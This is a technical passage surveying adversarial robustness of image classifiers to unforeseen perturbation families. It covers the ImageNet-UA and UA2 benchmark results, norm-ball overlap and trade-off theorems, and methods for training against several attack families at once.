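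The attacks in the table therefore run PGD on the settings. At each step, the program computes how the loss changes with each setting:

∇_δ L = Jᵀ ∇_x′ L

Here J records how each pixel value responds to each setting, and ∇_x′ L is the input gradient at the altered picture. The rest works as it does for pixel noise, so "unforeseen" attacks still depend on the model's gradient, even though they fall outside the family of perturbations used in training.

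The resulting perturbation may even be gradient-aligned. If the search starts at the unaltered picture, where the input gradient is g, a small gradient step on the settings with step size α changes the picture by about αJJᵀg, where J is the Jacobian of the picture with respect to the settings. The inner product of this change with g is α‖Jᵀg‖₂², which is never negative, so the first step can't point against the input gradient. Its cosine similarity with g may still be tiny if the settings allow few kinds of change. With a random start or after later steps, the perturbation can point in a different direction.

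ℓ1 noise needs a different search, because the attacker has to respect a total budget and also keep every pixel value between black and white. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm:

1. Compute the gradient at the current picture.
2. Rank all pixel values by the size of their gradient entry.
3. Starting from the original picture, push the highest-ranked values all the way to black or white, whichever the gradient favours, until the budget runs out.
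4. Average the result with those of the earlier rounds.

Their largest ℓ1 budget, 612,000 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, is enough to turn 2,400 of a picture's 150,528 values from black to white.

### The search still matters

A weak search can make a network look robust to these families too. In one comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues, average accuracy was 74.1% under a random grid search with 1,000 tries per picture and 7.2% under the gradient search. They also tested an adversarially trained Swin-small, a type of transformer network, on eight attacks. Its accuracy was 71.1% on unaltered pictures and averaged 58.2% when the attacks' settings were random. The average fell to about 50% with settings computed on another network, and to 21.4% with settings computed using Swin-small's own gradient.

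The search can also reverse which network looks better. The table compares three versions of ResNet-50 under the same eight attacks, with random settings and with optimised ones:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Random settings | Optimised settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| ℓ2, ε = 5 | 56.1% | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 54.5% | 40.6% | 10.0% |

The ordinary network is 12 to 15 points ahead when the fog or snow settings are random, but both adversarially trained networks overtake it when the settings are optimised. All three keep roughly three quarters of their clean accuracy under random settings, so the adversarially trained networks fall behind mainly because their clean accuracy is about 20 points lower. A test with random fog or snow therefore can't replace one with optimised fog or snow.

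Evaluators can misjudge even whether training against ℓ∞ noise protects against ℓ2 noise. Two well-known papers had reported that networks trained against ℓ∞ noise on MNIST also resist ℓ2 noise. In *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) repeated the test with what they call a second-order attack. Like Rossolini's DN attack, it averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the picture, and it can make progress even where the loss is almost flat at the picture itself.

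| Trained with PGD on | ℓ2 PGD | ℓ2 second-order | ℓ∞ PGD | ℓ∞ second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 noise | 97.0% | 96.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ noise | 92.8% | 0.0% | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| Both in turn | 73.2% | 18.3% | 82.2% | 84.2% |

(MNIST accuracy, with budgets of 4.0 in ℓ2 and 0.3 in ℓ∞.)

The network trained on ℓ∞ noise resisted both PGD and the second-order attack when they used ℓ∞ noise. Its robustness seemed to carry over almost completely to ℓ2 noise when tested with PGD, but the second-order attack with ℓ2 noise reduced its accuracy to zero.

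The ℓ2 budget of 4.0 is large, and some of the altered digits look visibly distorted. With half that budget, the second-order attack still cut accuracy to 41.0%. But Li and colleagues saw nothing similar on CIFAR-10. MNIST is also the dataset on which Square Attack beats gradient attacks, so this result may reflect gradient masking on MNIST more than a general property of ℓ∞ training.

### Transfer between five families

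Kang and colleagues measured how robustness to one attack transfers to others on larger images. They used ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, and five perturbation families: ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 noise, JPEG-space noise and elastic warps. Each family had six or seven budgets, giving 32 attacks in total. They trained ResNet-50 networks against these attacks and tested every network against all 32.

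Training against elastic warps transferred worst to the other families. With a budget of 4 or more, it generally raised accuracy against elastic warps of that size but lowered accuracy against all the other families. The harm appeared only at large budgets, so a study with a single small budget would have missed it. Kang and colleagues were not confident that their elastic search found the most damaging warps, even with 100 steps, so the accuracy figures against elastic warps may be too high.

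ℓ2 training did slightly better than ℓ∞ training overall. Networks trained on ℓ2 noise had slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ noise but higher accuracy against the four other families, ℓ2 noise included. This held at every training budget at which ℓ∞ training was useful.

Such comparisons depend on how strong each attack is. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 is not comparable to an elastic budget of 8. If the evaluator tests one family only at mild budgets and another only at severe ones, the second will look more dangerous. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this by deliberately choosing uneven ranges from their own results, which made the ℓ1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they were.

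They suggest two rules for choosing a range of attack budgets. Under attack at the smallest budget, an adversarially trained network should be about as accurate as an ordinary network is on unaltered pictures. At the largest budget, the attack should either substantially cut the accuracy of adversarially trained networks or change the pictures enough to confuse people.

### The first ImageNet-UA

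The 2019 version of ImageNet-UA turned this kind of study into a benchmark, adding fog, snow and Gabor noise to the five families. The evaluation covered 48 networks trained on ImageNet-100, one for each combination of eight attacks and six budgets, and tested each network against all eight attacks.

To make scores comparable across attacks, the benchmark measures a network against the best defence that knew the attack in advance. The project's code page, *advex-uar*, by Kang, Sun and colleagues, defines ATA(A, ε) as the best accuracy that adversarially trained networks reach against attack A at budget ε. The score of a network M, its unforeseen attack robustness or UAR, is

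UAR(A, M) = 100 · [ Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M) ] / [ ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆) ]

where Acc is the accuracy of M under the attack. A score near 100 means that the network does about as well as one trained for that attack.

The reference values for four of the attacks are:

| Attack | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | ε₄ | ε₅ | ε₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 |
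| JPEG-space noise | 85.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.8 | 34.8 | 1.1 |
| Elastic warp | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 |
| Fog | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 |

Suppose a network's accuracy against elastic warps is 80%, 70%, 50%, 20%, 5% and 0% at the six budgets. These accuracies add up to 225 and the reference values to 402.3, so the UAR is 100 × 225 / 402.3, or about 56.

To choose the budgets, the researchers first looked for the widest range at which people could still recognise the pictures. They then calibrated the attacks on adversarially trained networks because, as OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) explains, an attack makes full use of a large budget only against a strong defence. For each attack, they picked six budgets whose reference accuracies roughly match those for ℓ∞ noise at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on a 0 to 255 scale.

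The match is close at small budgets but not at the largest one, where the reference accuracy is 1.1% for JPEG-space noise and 64.7% for fog. The same failures can therefore lower a score by different amounts. A network that equals the reference at the four smallest budgets and gets everything wrong at the two largest would score 90 against JPEG-space noise and about 71 against fog.

The attacks in this version also aim at a random wrong class, which probably raises all the accuracies, those of the reference networks included.

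The main result concerns the six attacks that remain after setting aside ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise:

| Training | UAR against ℓ∞ noise | Mean UAR over the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 4,800 | 80.4 | 50.5 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16, and ℓ2, ε = 4,800, together | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Stronger ℓ∞ training raised both scores up to ε = 4. Beyond that, the score against ℓ∞ noise kept rising while the mean over the other attacks fell. An evaluator who tested only with ℓ∞ noise would have preferred the network trained at ε = 32, although its mean score against the other attacks was more than ten points lower.

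In one example from OpenAI, training against ℓ∞ noise at first improved robustness to both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise. With harder training, robustness to ℓ1 noise declined, while accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack stayed about the same.

Adversarial training still did far better than ordinary training, which had a mean score of 14.0. Even the network trained at ε = 32 scored more than twice as high, and the best ℓ2-trained network reached 50.7. ℓ2 training substantially improved the score against every attack except fog. The improvement extended to elastic warps, snow and Gabor noise, which look nothing like ℓ2 noise.

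Training against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise together took twice the computation and raised the best mean by only 0.2 points. Other combinations did worse than training on one family alone. Networks trained on ℓ∞ noise and elastic warps together were never as robust to elastic warps as the best elastic-trained network.

Some gains came without any attacks in training. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image changes, raised the mean score of an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered images. Training a larger network on about a billion extra images raised its score by less than six points. Both gains were far smaller than those from ℓ2 training.

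### The 2023 version

Kaufmann and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark in 2023 with nineteen attacks outside the ℓp families, eighteen of them new, and a different score. Its values are not comparable with UAR. The new score, UA2, is the plain average of accuracy under eight core attacks, each at a medium budget:

UA2 = (1/8) · Σ_A Acc(A, ε_A, M)

Four of the core attacks use families from the earlier version: JPEG-space noise, elastic warps, snow, and Gabor noise. The other four are new. "Wood" overlays tree rings, "glitch" shifts the colours in horizontal bars, "kaleidoscope" adds coloured polygons, and "pixel" makes parts of the picture blocky. Fog and colour shifts are among the eleven attacks outside the core set, so a high UA2 doesn't show that a network can handle either.

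To check that the attacks leave the content recognisable, the researchers asked people to label the pictures. People chose the right label for 95.4% of the unaltered pictures and 91.2% of the altered ones. Glitch was the hardest, at 80.2%. The networks did much worse:

| Network and training | Unaltered pictures | ℓ∞ PGD, 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
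| ResNet-50, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2, ε = 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

(ConvNeXt is a newer type of convolutional network, ViT is a transformer for images, and DINOv2 learned from a very large collection of unlabelled pictures.)

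Both adversarially trained ResNet-50s score higher than the ordinary ResNet-50 on all eight attacks, although the gain is sometimes tiny. Against kaleidoscope, the ordinary network scores 0.0%, the ℓ2-trained one 0.3% and the ℓ∞-trained one 0.7%.

Architecture and pretraining matter about as much as adversarial training. A normally trained ConvNeXt-V2-large has no measurable robustness to ℓ∞ noise but beats both adversarially trained ResNet-50s on UA2. Its lead depends on the attack, since its accuracy is 39.1% under elastic warps but 0.0% under JPEG-space noise. ConvNeXt-V2 networks, which add a stage of pretraining and a new normalisation layer, also score higher than first-generation ConvNeXts of the same size (19.1% against 10.6% at 198 million parameters).

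DINOv2's first place is less certain. Its accuracy under ℓ∞ noise of 4/255 was 15.3% with PGD, but fell to 0.8% with Auto-PGD and to 0.0% when the targeted version of Auto-PGD was added. The same stronger attacks lowered the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight core attacks also rely on PGD, so accuracy under them may overstate DINOv2's robustness too.

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline because on ResNet-50 it reached an average of 13.9%, compared with 10.0% for ℓ∞ training. That lead comes entirely from one attack, JPEG-space noise, against which the ℓ2-trained network scored 39.7% and the ℓ∞-trained one 6.9%. Without that attack, the averages are 10.2% for ℓ2 training and 10.4% for ℓ∞ training. The two were also nearly equal on CIFAR-10 with a thousand times as many training pictures from an image generator, at 51.2% and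 51.5%.

The 2023 results cover too narrow a range of training budgets to confirm or refute the earlier decline under very strong ℓ∞ training. For ResNet-50, UA2 rose from 6.4% to 10.0% as the budget grew from 2/255 to 8/255, the largest reported, whereas the earlier budgets went up to 32/255.

### Fine noise, fog and contrast

Tests on random corruptions show which kinds of change adversarial training handles well. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, sorted these corruptions by frequency. Any picture is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture, as in a sky that darkens toward one side, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next. Random pixel noise contains much more high-frequency content than natural pictures do. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change low frequencies.

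Yin and colleagues measured a network's sensitivity by adding one wave at a time to the test pictures, each with the same ℓ2 norm, and recording the error rate. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much more robust than the ordinary one at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the very lowest. In a separate test with noise confined to the lowest frequencies, its error rate was more than twice the ordinary network's.

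They also tested both networks on CIFAR-10-C, a set of fifteen corruptions at five levels of severity. The last two columns give the loss relative to each network's accuracy on unaltered pictures:

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Points lost, ordinary | Points lost, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 87.3% | | |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 39.5 | 7.1 |
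| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 28.5 | 4.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | 23.5 | 5.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 6.3 | 14.6 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on eight of the fifteen corruptions and lowered it on seven. Most of those losses reflect the network's lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. Fog is the only corruption that lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by more points than the ordinary network's. The contrast figures are averages over all five severities, so they can understate the effect at the highest severity. Yin and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% under the most severe contrast change.

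These corruptions are random, so the results measure average accuracy, not worst-case accuracy. In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues likewise list common corruptions separately from ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Still, fog was also the exception in the first version of ImageNet-UA, where the attacker optimises the fog.

Other studies support the link with low frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato found a similar pattern in 2019, according to *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023). In *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022), Huang, Tao and colleagues attribute the robustness of adversarially trained networks to their greater reliance on low-frequency content. Yin and colleagues also found that PGD perturbations of the ordinary network spread over all frequencies, while those of the adversarially trained network concentrate in the low ones.

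Frequency doesn't fully explain robustness, however. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. It became more robust to single low-frequency waves but worse at recognising foggy pictures. Its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because most of the content in natural pictures is in the low ones.

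A single wave can also serve as an attack. On ImageNet, adding certain waves with an ℓ2 norm of 24 reduced accuracy to below 10%, although people could still recognise the pictures. Such a wave is a universal perturbation, meaning that the same wave is added to every image, apart from a random sign.

### Training for wider robustness

One way to cover more families is to train against any change that people would hardly notice. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) replaces the ℓp norm with LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to people by comparing an image classifier's internal responses to each picture. The attacker may make any change whose LPIPS distance stays within the budget, and perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains the network on the harmful ones. The allowed changes can include small warps and colour shifts as well as pixel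 noise, without a separate attack for each.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested PAT in the 2023 version of their benchmark, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| ℓ2, 4,800/255 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| PAT | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PAT with variational regularisation | 69.4% | 29.5% |

PAT beat ℓ2 training by 1.2 points and was also more accurate on unaltered pictures. (The paper's main text gives 22.6% for the best ℓp-trained network, which would make the lead 3.6 points.) Variational regularisation, which penalises variation in the network's higher-level features, added another 3.3 points but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 5.6 points. Training with PAT's estimate of human perception carries over to other kinds of change better than ℓp training does, but the network still gets about three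 quarters of the attacked pictures wrong.

On CIFAR-10, several other methods also improved on plain ℓ∞ training:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix alone | 95.1% | 15.0% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |
| Meta Noise Generator | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255, with generated pictures | 92.4% | 51.5% |

PixMix is a form of data augmentation, which alters training pictures without searching for harmful changes. It helped little on its own, but combining it with adversarial training gained six points and also raised accuracy on unaltered pictures. The Meta Noise Generator learns which noise to train on so that the network withstands several ℓp families at once. Its advantage also held against families other than ℓp noise.

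The model in the last row trained only on ℓ∞ noise, at half the usual budget, but on a thousand times as many images. It matched the Meta Noise Generator's robustness to unforeseen families and had higher clean accuracy. On this benchmark, more training images improved that robustness about as much as more varied noise did.

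## Why robustness to one family need not carry over to another

Some transfer of robustness between perturbation families follows from geometry alone. If one set of perturbations contains another, a model that is robust to the larger set must also be robust to the smaller one. Perturbation families do overlap, but at the usual budgets the overlap is too small to guarantee much transfer.

### How norm balls overlap

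A norm ball contains all changes whose norm stays within a budget. For any change δ to d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ and ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d ‖δ‖₂ ≤ d ‖δ‖∞

The three norms agree when only one value changes, and they differ most when all values change equally. The table applies this to 10,000 values, with budgets close to those commonly used for CIFAR-10:

| A model that resists all | also resists ℓ1 noise up to | ℓ2 noise up to | ℓ∞ noise up to |
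|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 noise up to 12 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.0012 |
| ℓ2 noise up to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| ℓ∞ noise up to 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to 0.03 guarantees robustness to ℓ2 perturbations only up to the same size, because a larger ℓ2 perturbation can change a single input value by more than 0.03.

The perturbations that attacks find also tend to lie outside the overlap. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) attacked ordinary networks on four image datasets. None of the ℓ1 perturbations met the ℓ∞ budget, and none of the ℓ∞ perturbations met the ℓ1 budget.

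Robustness can diverge widely even between linear classifiers. The one from the earlier example has 10,000 small weights and gives a picture a score of 0.5. The table compares it with a classifier that gives the same score but uses a single input:

| Weights | ℓ1 noise needed | ℓ2 noise needed | ℓ∞ noise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 weights of 0.01 or −0.01 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| One weight of 1, the rest 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

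The two classifiers are equally robust to ℓ2 noise. But the one that spreads its weight over all inputs is 100 times as robust to ℓ1 noise as the other, and only 1/100 as robust to ℓ∞ noise.

### Robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ covers the norms between them

A model that resists both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise gets some robustness to ℓ2 noise for free. With budgets of 12 and 0.03, a harmful perturbation has to exceed both. The shortest one in ℓ2 moves one value by 0.03 and spreads the remaining 11.97 evenly over the other 9,999. In general, Croce and Hein prove that its length is

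√( ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(d − 1) )

which is 0.123 here, barely more than the 0.12 that follows from the ℓ1 budget alone.

For a linear classifier, the guarantee is almost five times as large. Let m be the score and w the weights:

1. ℓ1 noise of 12 can lower the score by 12 times the largest weight, so robustness to it means that the largest weight is at most m/12.
2. ℓ∞ noise of 0.03 can lower the score by 0.03 times the sum of all weights, so that sum is at most m/0.03. (Both steps ignore the weights' signs.)
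3. The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest weight times the sum of the weights, or m²/0.36.
4. The shortest harmful ℓ2 perturbation has length m/‖w‖₂, which is therefore at least √0.36 = 0.6.

Because a linear classifier's boundary is flat, if two perturbations leave its answer unchanged, so does every perturbation on the straight line between them. A linear classifier that is robust within an ℓ1 ball of radius ε₁ and an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε∞ is therefore also robust within their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of their points. The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside this hull has radius √(ε₁ε∞) when ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, and a radius very close to that when the ratio is large but not whole. This radius does not depend on the input dimension.

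On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 12 and 8/255, the general formula guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 0.22, and the linear formula guarantees 0.62. The usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lies between them, so the guarantee covers it only if the network behaves like a linear classifier. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged, are linear within regions of the input space. If the region around an image is large enough to contain both balls, the larger guarantee holds exactly.

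Croce and Hein trained small networks with a penalty that pushes the edges of these regions, and the decision boundaries, away from the training pictures. For CIFAR-10 they chose budgets of 2 in ℓ1, 0.1 in ℓ2 and 2/255 in ℓ∞, which are between a sixth and a quarter of the usual ones. They proved that one network classifies at least 35.4% of the test pictures correctly under any perturbation within any of the three budgets, and their attacks showed that the true figure is at most 36.2%. A network adversarially trained on all three norms classified 42.9% correctly under the same attacks, but Croce and Hein could not prove it robust on any picture.

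For larger networks there is evidence but no proof. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on several pairs of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets, where each pair had the same product. The general formula predicts ℓ2 radii from 0.13 to 0.44 for these pairs, while the linear one predicts about 0.62 for all of them. The networks were about equally robust to ℓ2 noise, as the linear formula predicts.

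### Data on which two families exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some data no classifier can resist both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise, however it was trained. They call two such families mutually exclusive perturbations. Their example has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers:

- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
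- Each of the weak features x₁ to x_d follows a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

With d = 10,000 and α = 2, each weak feature averages only 0.02 or −0.02, so one alone is almost useless for predicting the class. But their sum averages 200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time.

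An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.04 can move the average of every weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02, but can hardly change the strong feature. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can change the strong feature from 1 to −1. If the attacker uses that budget on the weak features instead, their sum changes by only 2.

| The classifier uses | No attack | ℓ∞ noise of 0.04 | ℓ1 noise of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
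| The strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| The sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

Combining the features doesn't help. The theorem states that any classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least 1/2, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The proof compares altered inputs from opposite classes:

1. Take inputs of class +1 and let the ℓ∞ attacker flip the weak features. The strong feature now points to +1 and the weak ones to −1.
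2. Take inputs of class −1 and let the ℓ1 attacker flip the strong feature. Again the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1.
3. These two groups of altered inputs have exactly the same distribution. If the classifier answers "+1" with probability p, it is right with probability p on the inputs from class +1 and 1 − p on those from class −1.
4. The same holds for class −1 under the ℓ∞ attack and class +1 under the ℓ1 attack. The classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to 1.
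5. An attacker who looks for the worst perturbation does at least as much damage as these fixed shifts.

A second theorem covers ℓ∞ noise combined with rotations and shifts. The features form a grid, and a small rotation or shift can move the strong feature to any of N positions, where it is hard to tell from the weak ones. A classifier that ignores all these positions is robust to the movement but must rely on the weak features, which ℓ∞ noise can flip. The average error is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 49.

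Neither theorem is about photographs, and Tramèr and Boneh point out that their data are much simpler than real data. They suggest only that current networks may rely on superficial patterns with similar properties. The conflict also depends on the budgets. If the ℓ∞ budget in the example falls from 0.04 to 0.01, a classifier that sums the weak features is right 84% of the time under ℓ∞ noise and still 97.6% of the time under ℓ1 noise, so one classifier resists both.

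### The trade-off on real pictures

To look for the same conflict in real pictures, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on one family at a time and on several together. For several families, they trained either on the most harmful perturbation of each picture or on one perturbation from every family. Without a trade-off, a single network could match each specialised network on its own family. Its union accuracy, the share of pictures it gets right under every family, could then equal the lowest of the specialised networks' scores:

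| Data and families | Possible without a trade-off | Trained on every family | Trained on the worst family |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise | 71.8% | 49.9% | 52.4% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ noise and rotations | 91.4% | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise | 66.2% | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ noise and rotations | 71.0% | 65.2% | 65.7% |

(Union accuracy on 1,000 test pictures. "Rotations" includes shifts.)

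Three of the four best results fall 5 to 8 points short, but training on several families still far outperforms training on one. The CIFAR-10 network trained only on ℓ∞ noise has 71.0% accuracy under that noise but 8.9% under rotations. The one trained only on rotations has 82.5% accuracy under rotations and 0.0% under ℓ∞ noise.

The gap of almost 20 points for the three norms on MNIST comes partly from gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of a network trained on ℓ∞ noise of 0.3 had filters that respond only when a pixel exceeds about 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are black, and ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks can raise them past the threshold while an ℓ∞ attack cannot. But the filters have zero gradient at a black pixel, so the gradient doesn't show which pixels PGD should raise. The network kept 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD and only 14.0% under a decision-based attack.

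The networks trained on all three norms learned the same thresholds, so PGD training on ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise partly rewarded them for having uninformative gradients. The network trained on the worst family had 75.7% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD but 59.7% under the decision-based attack.

#### Attacks that mix families

An attacker can also divide the budget between two families, for example by rotating a picture up to half as far as allowed and adding noise of half the allowed size. Against a linear classifier, mixing two kinds of noise is no stronger than using the more effective one alone, because the mixture lowers the score by a weighted average of what the two full attacks achieve. This argument doesn't apply to rotations, because they don't add a fixed change to the picture, and Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing rotations with ℓ∞ noise can be strictly stronger than either attack alone.

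A network that resists each perturbation family separately may still fail when an attacker combines them. On CIFAR-10, mixing ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise lowered the networks' accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%, but mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations lowered it from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, the mixture with rotations lowered it from 83.8% to 62.6%.

### A bound from how far the features move

The guarantees so far concern particular families. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, look for a property of the network that limits the damage from unknown ones. They split the network into a part h that computes features and a part g that turns them into an answer. The variation of h over a perturbation set N is

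V(h, N) = the average over pictures of the largest ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ for any x₁ and x₂ in N(x)

where N(x) contains all the allowed versions of picture x. Suppose training used a set S and the attacker uses a larger set T that contains S. Then

(loss under T) − (loss under S) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

The constant σ limits how much a change in the features can change the output of g, and ρ limits how much a change in that output can change the loss. The result holds because the worst picture in S also belongs to T, so its features differ from those of the worst picture in T by no more than the variation over T. The rest of the network, g, can magnify this difference by at most a factor of σ, and the loss can magnify it by at most a further factor of ρ.

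The bound can be too loose to be useful. With cross-entropy, ρ is √2, and if h outputs the class scores directly, σ is 1. A variation of 2 then allows the loss to rise by 2.8, which is more than the total loss of 2.3 from guessing uniformly among ten classes.

More seriously, the trainer doesn't know T and can measure the variation only over S. The bound helps during training only if a small variation over S implies a small one over T. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal express this condition with an expansion function s, which increases from s(0) = 0 and satisfies V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h the network could learn. They prove that such a function exists for norm balls when the features are linear and the weights don't stretch some directions far more than others. For deep networks, its existence remains a conjecture. In measurements on several hundred versions of ResNet-18,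 the variation over T stayed below a linear function of the variation over S with a fairly small slope, which supports the conjecture only for networks trained like these.

They then added the variation over S to the training loss as a penalty. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained on ℓ∞ noise of 8/255, this had the following effect:

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 82.8% | 72.9% |
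| ℓ∞ noise, 8/255 | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| ℓ∞ noise, 12/255 | 28.1% | 33.7% |
| ℓ2 noise, 1.0 | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Small warps | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| All of these and colour shifts | 2.5% | 12.6% |

(The accuracies against unforeseen families also count the pictures lost to ℓ∞ noise of 8/255.)

Robustness to warps rose fourfold, although the training included no warps. But robustness to ℓ2 noise did not improve, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by ten points.

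### Training on several families at once

When the trainer knows the families in advance, the simplest method is to include them all. The variants differ in how they combine the attacks:

- **Worst of the set (MAX)** runs an attack from every family on each picture and trains on the perturbation with the highest loss.
- **Average (AVG)** runs the same attacks but trains on all the results.
- **Steepest step (MSD)**, by Maini and colleagues, runs a single PGD search. At every step it tries one move for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most.
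- **Random choice (SAT)**, by Madaan and colleagues, draws one family at random for each batch.
- **Extreme norms (E-AT)**, by Croce and Hein, draws only ℓ1 or ℓ∞ noise and relies on the convex hull argument for ℓ2. The family on which the network currently makes more errors comes up more often. With error rates of 60% and 40%, for example, it comes up in 60% of the batches.

Croce and Hein compared the methods on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with each method, and also fine-tuned one that already resisted ℓ∞ noise for just three epochs:

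| Method | Seconds per epoch | Union accuracy, fine-tuned | Union accuracy, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise only | 151 | 7.7% (before fine-tuning) | 6.3% |
| SAT | 161 | 41.0% | 40.4% |
| AVG | 479 | 40.6% | 40.1% |
| MAX | 466 | 42.2% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 306 | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 160 | 42.2% | 42.4% |

Three epochs produced most of the gain. MAX and MSD gave the best results for training from scratch, but they needed two to three times as much computation as training on one perturbation family. E-AT came within two points of them with about as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

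Fine-tuning also takes little enough compute to be practical for much larger networks. Three epochs of E-AT raised the union accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 from 8.1% to 51.2%. Its accuracy rose from 8.1% to 58.3% under ℓ1 perturbations and from 66.9% to 78.2% under ℓ2, but fell from 65.6% to 54.3% under ℓ∞. On ImageNet, one epoch raised the union accuracy of a small transformer, XCiT-S, from 2.7% to 26.7%.

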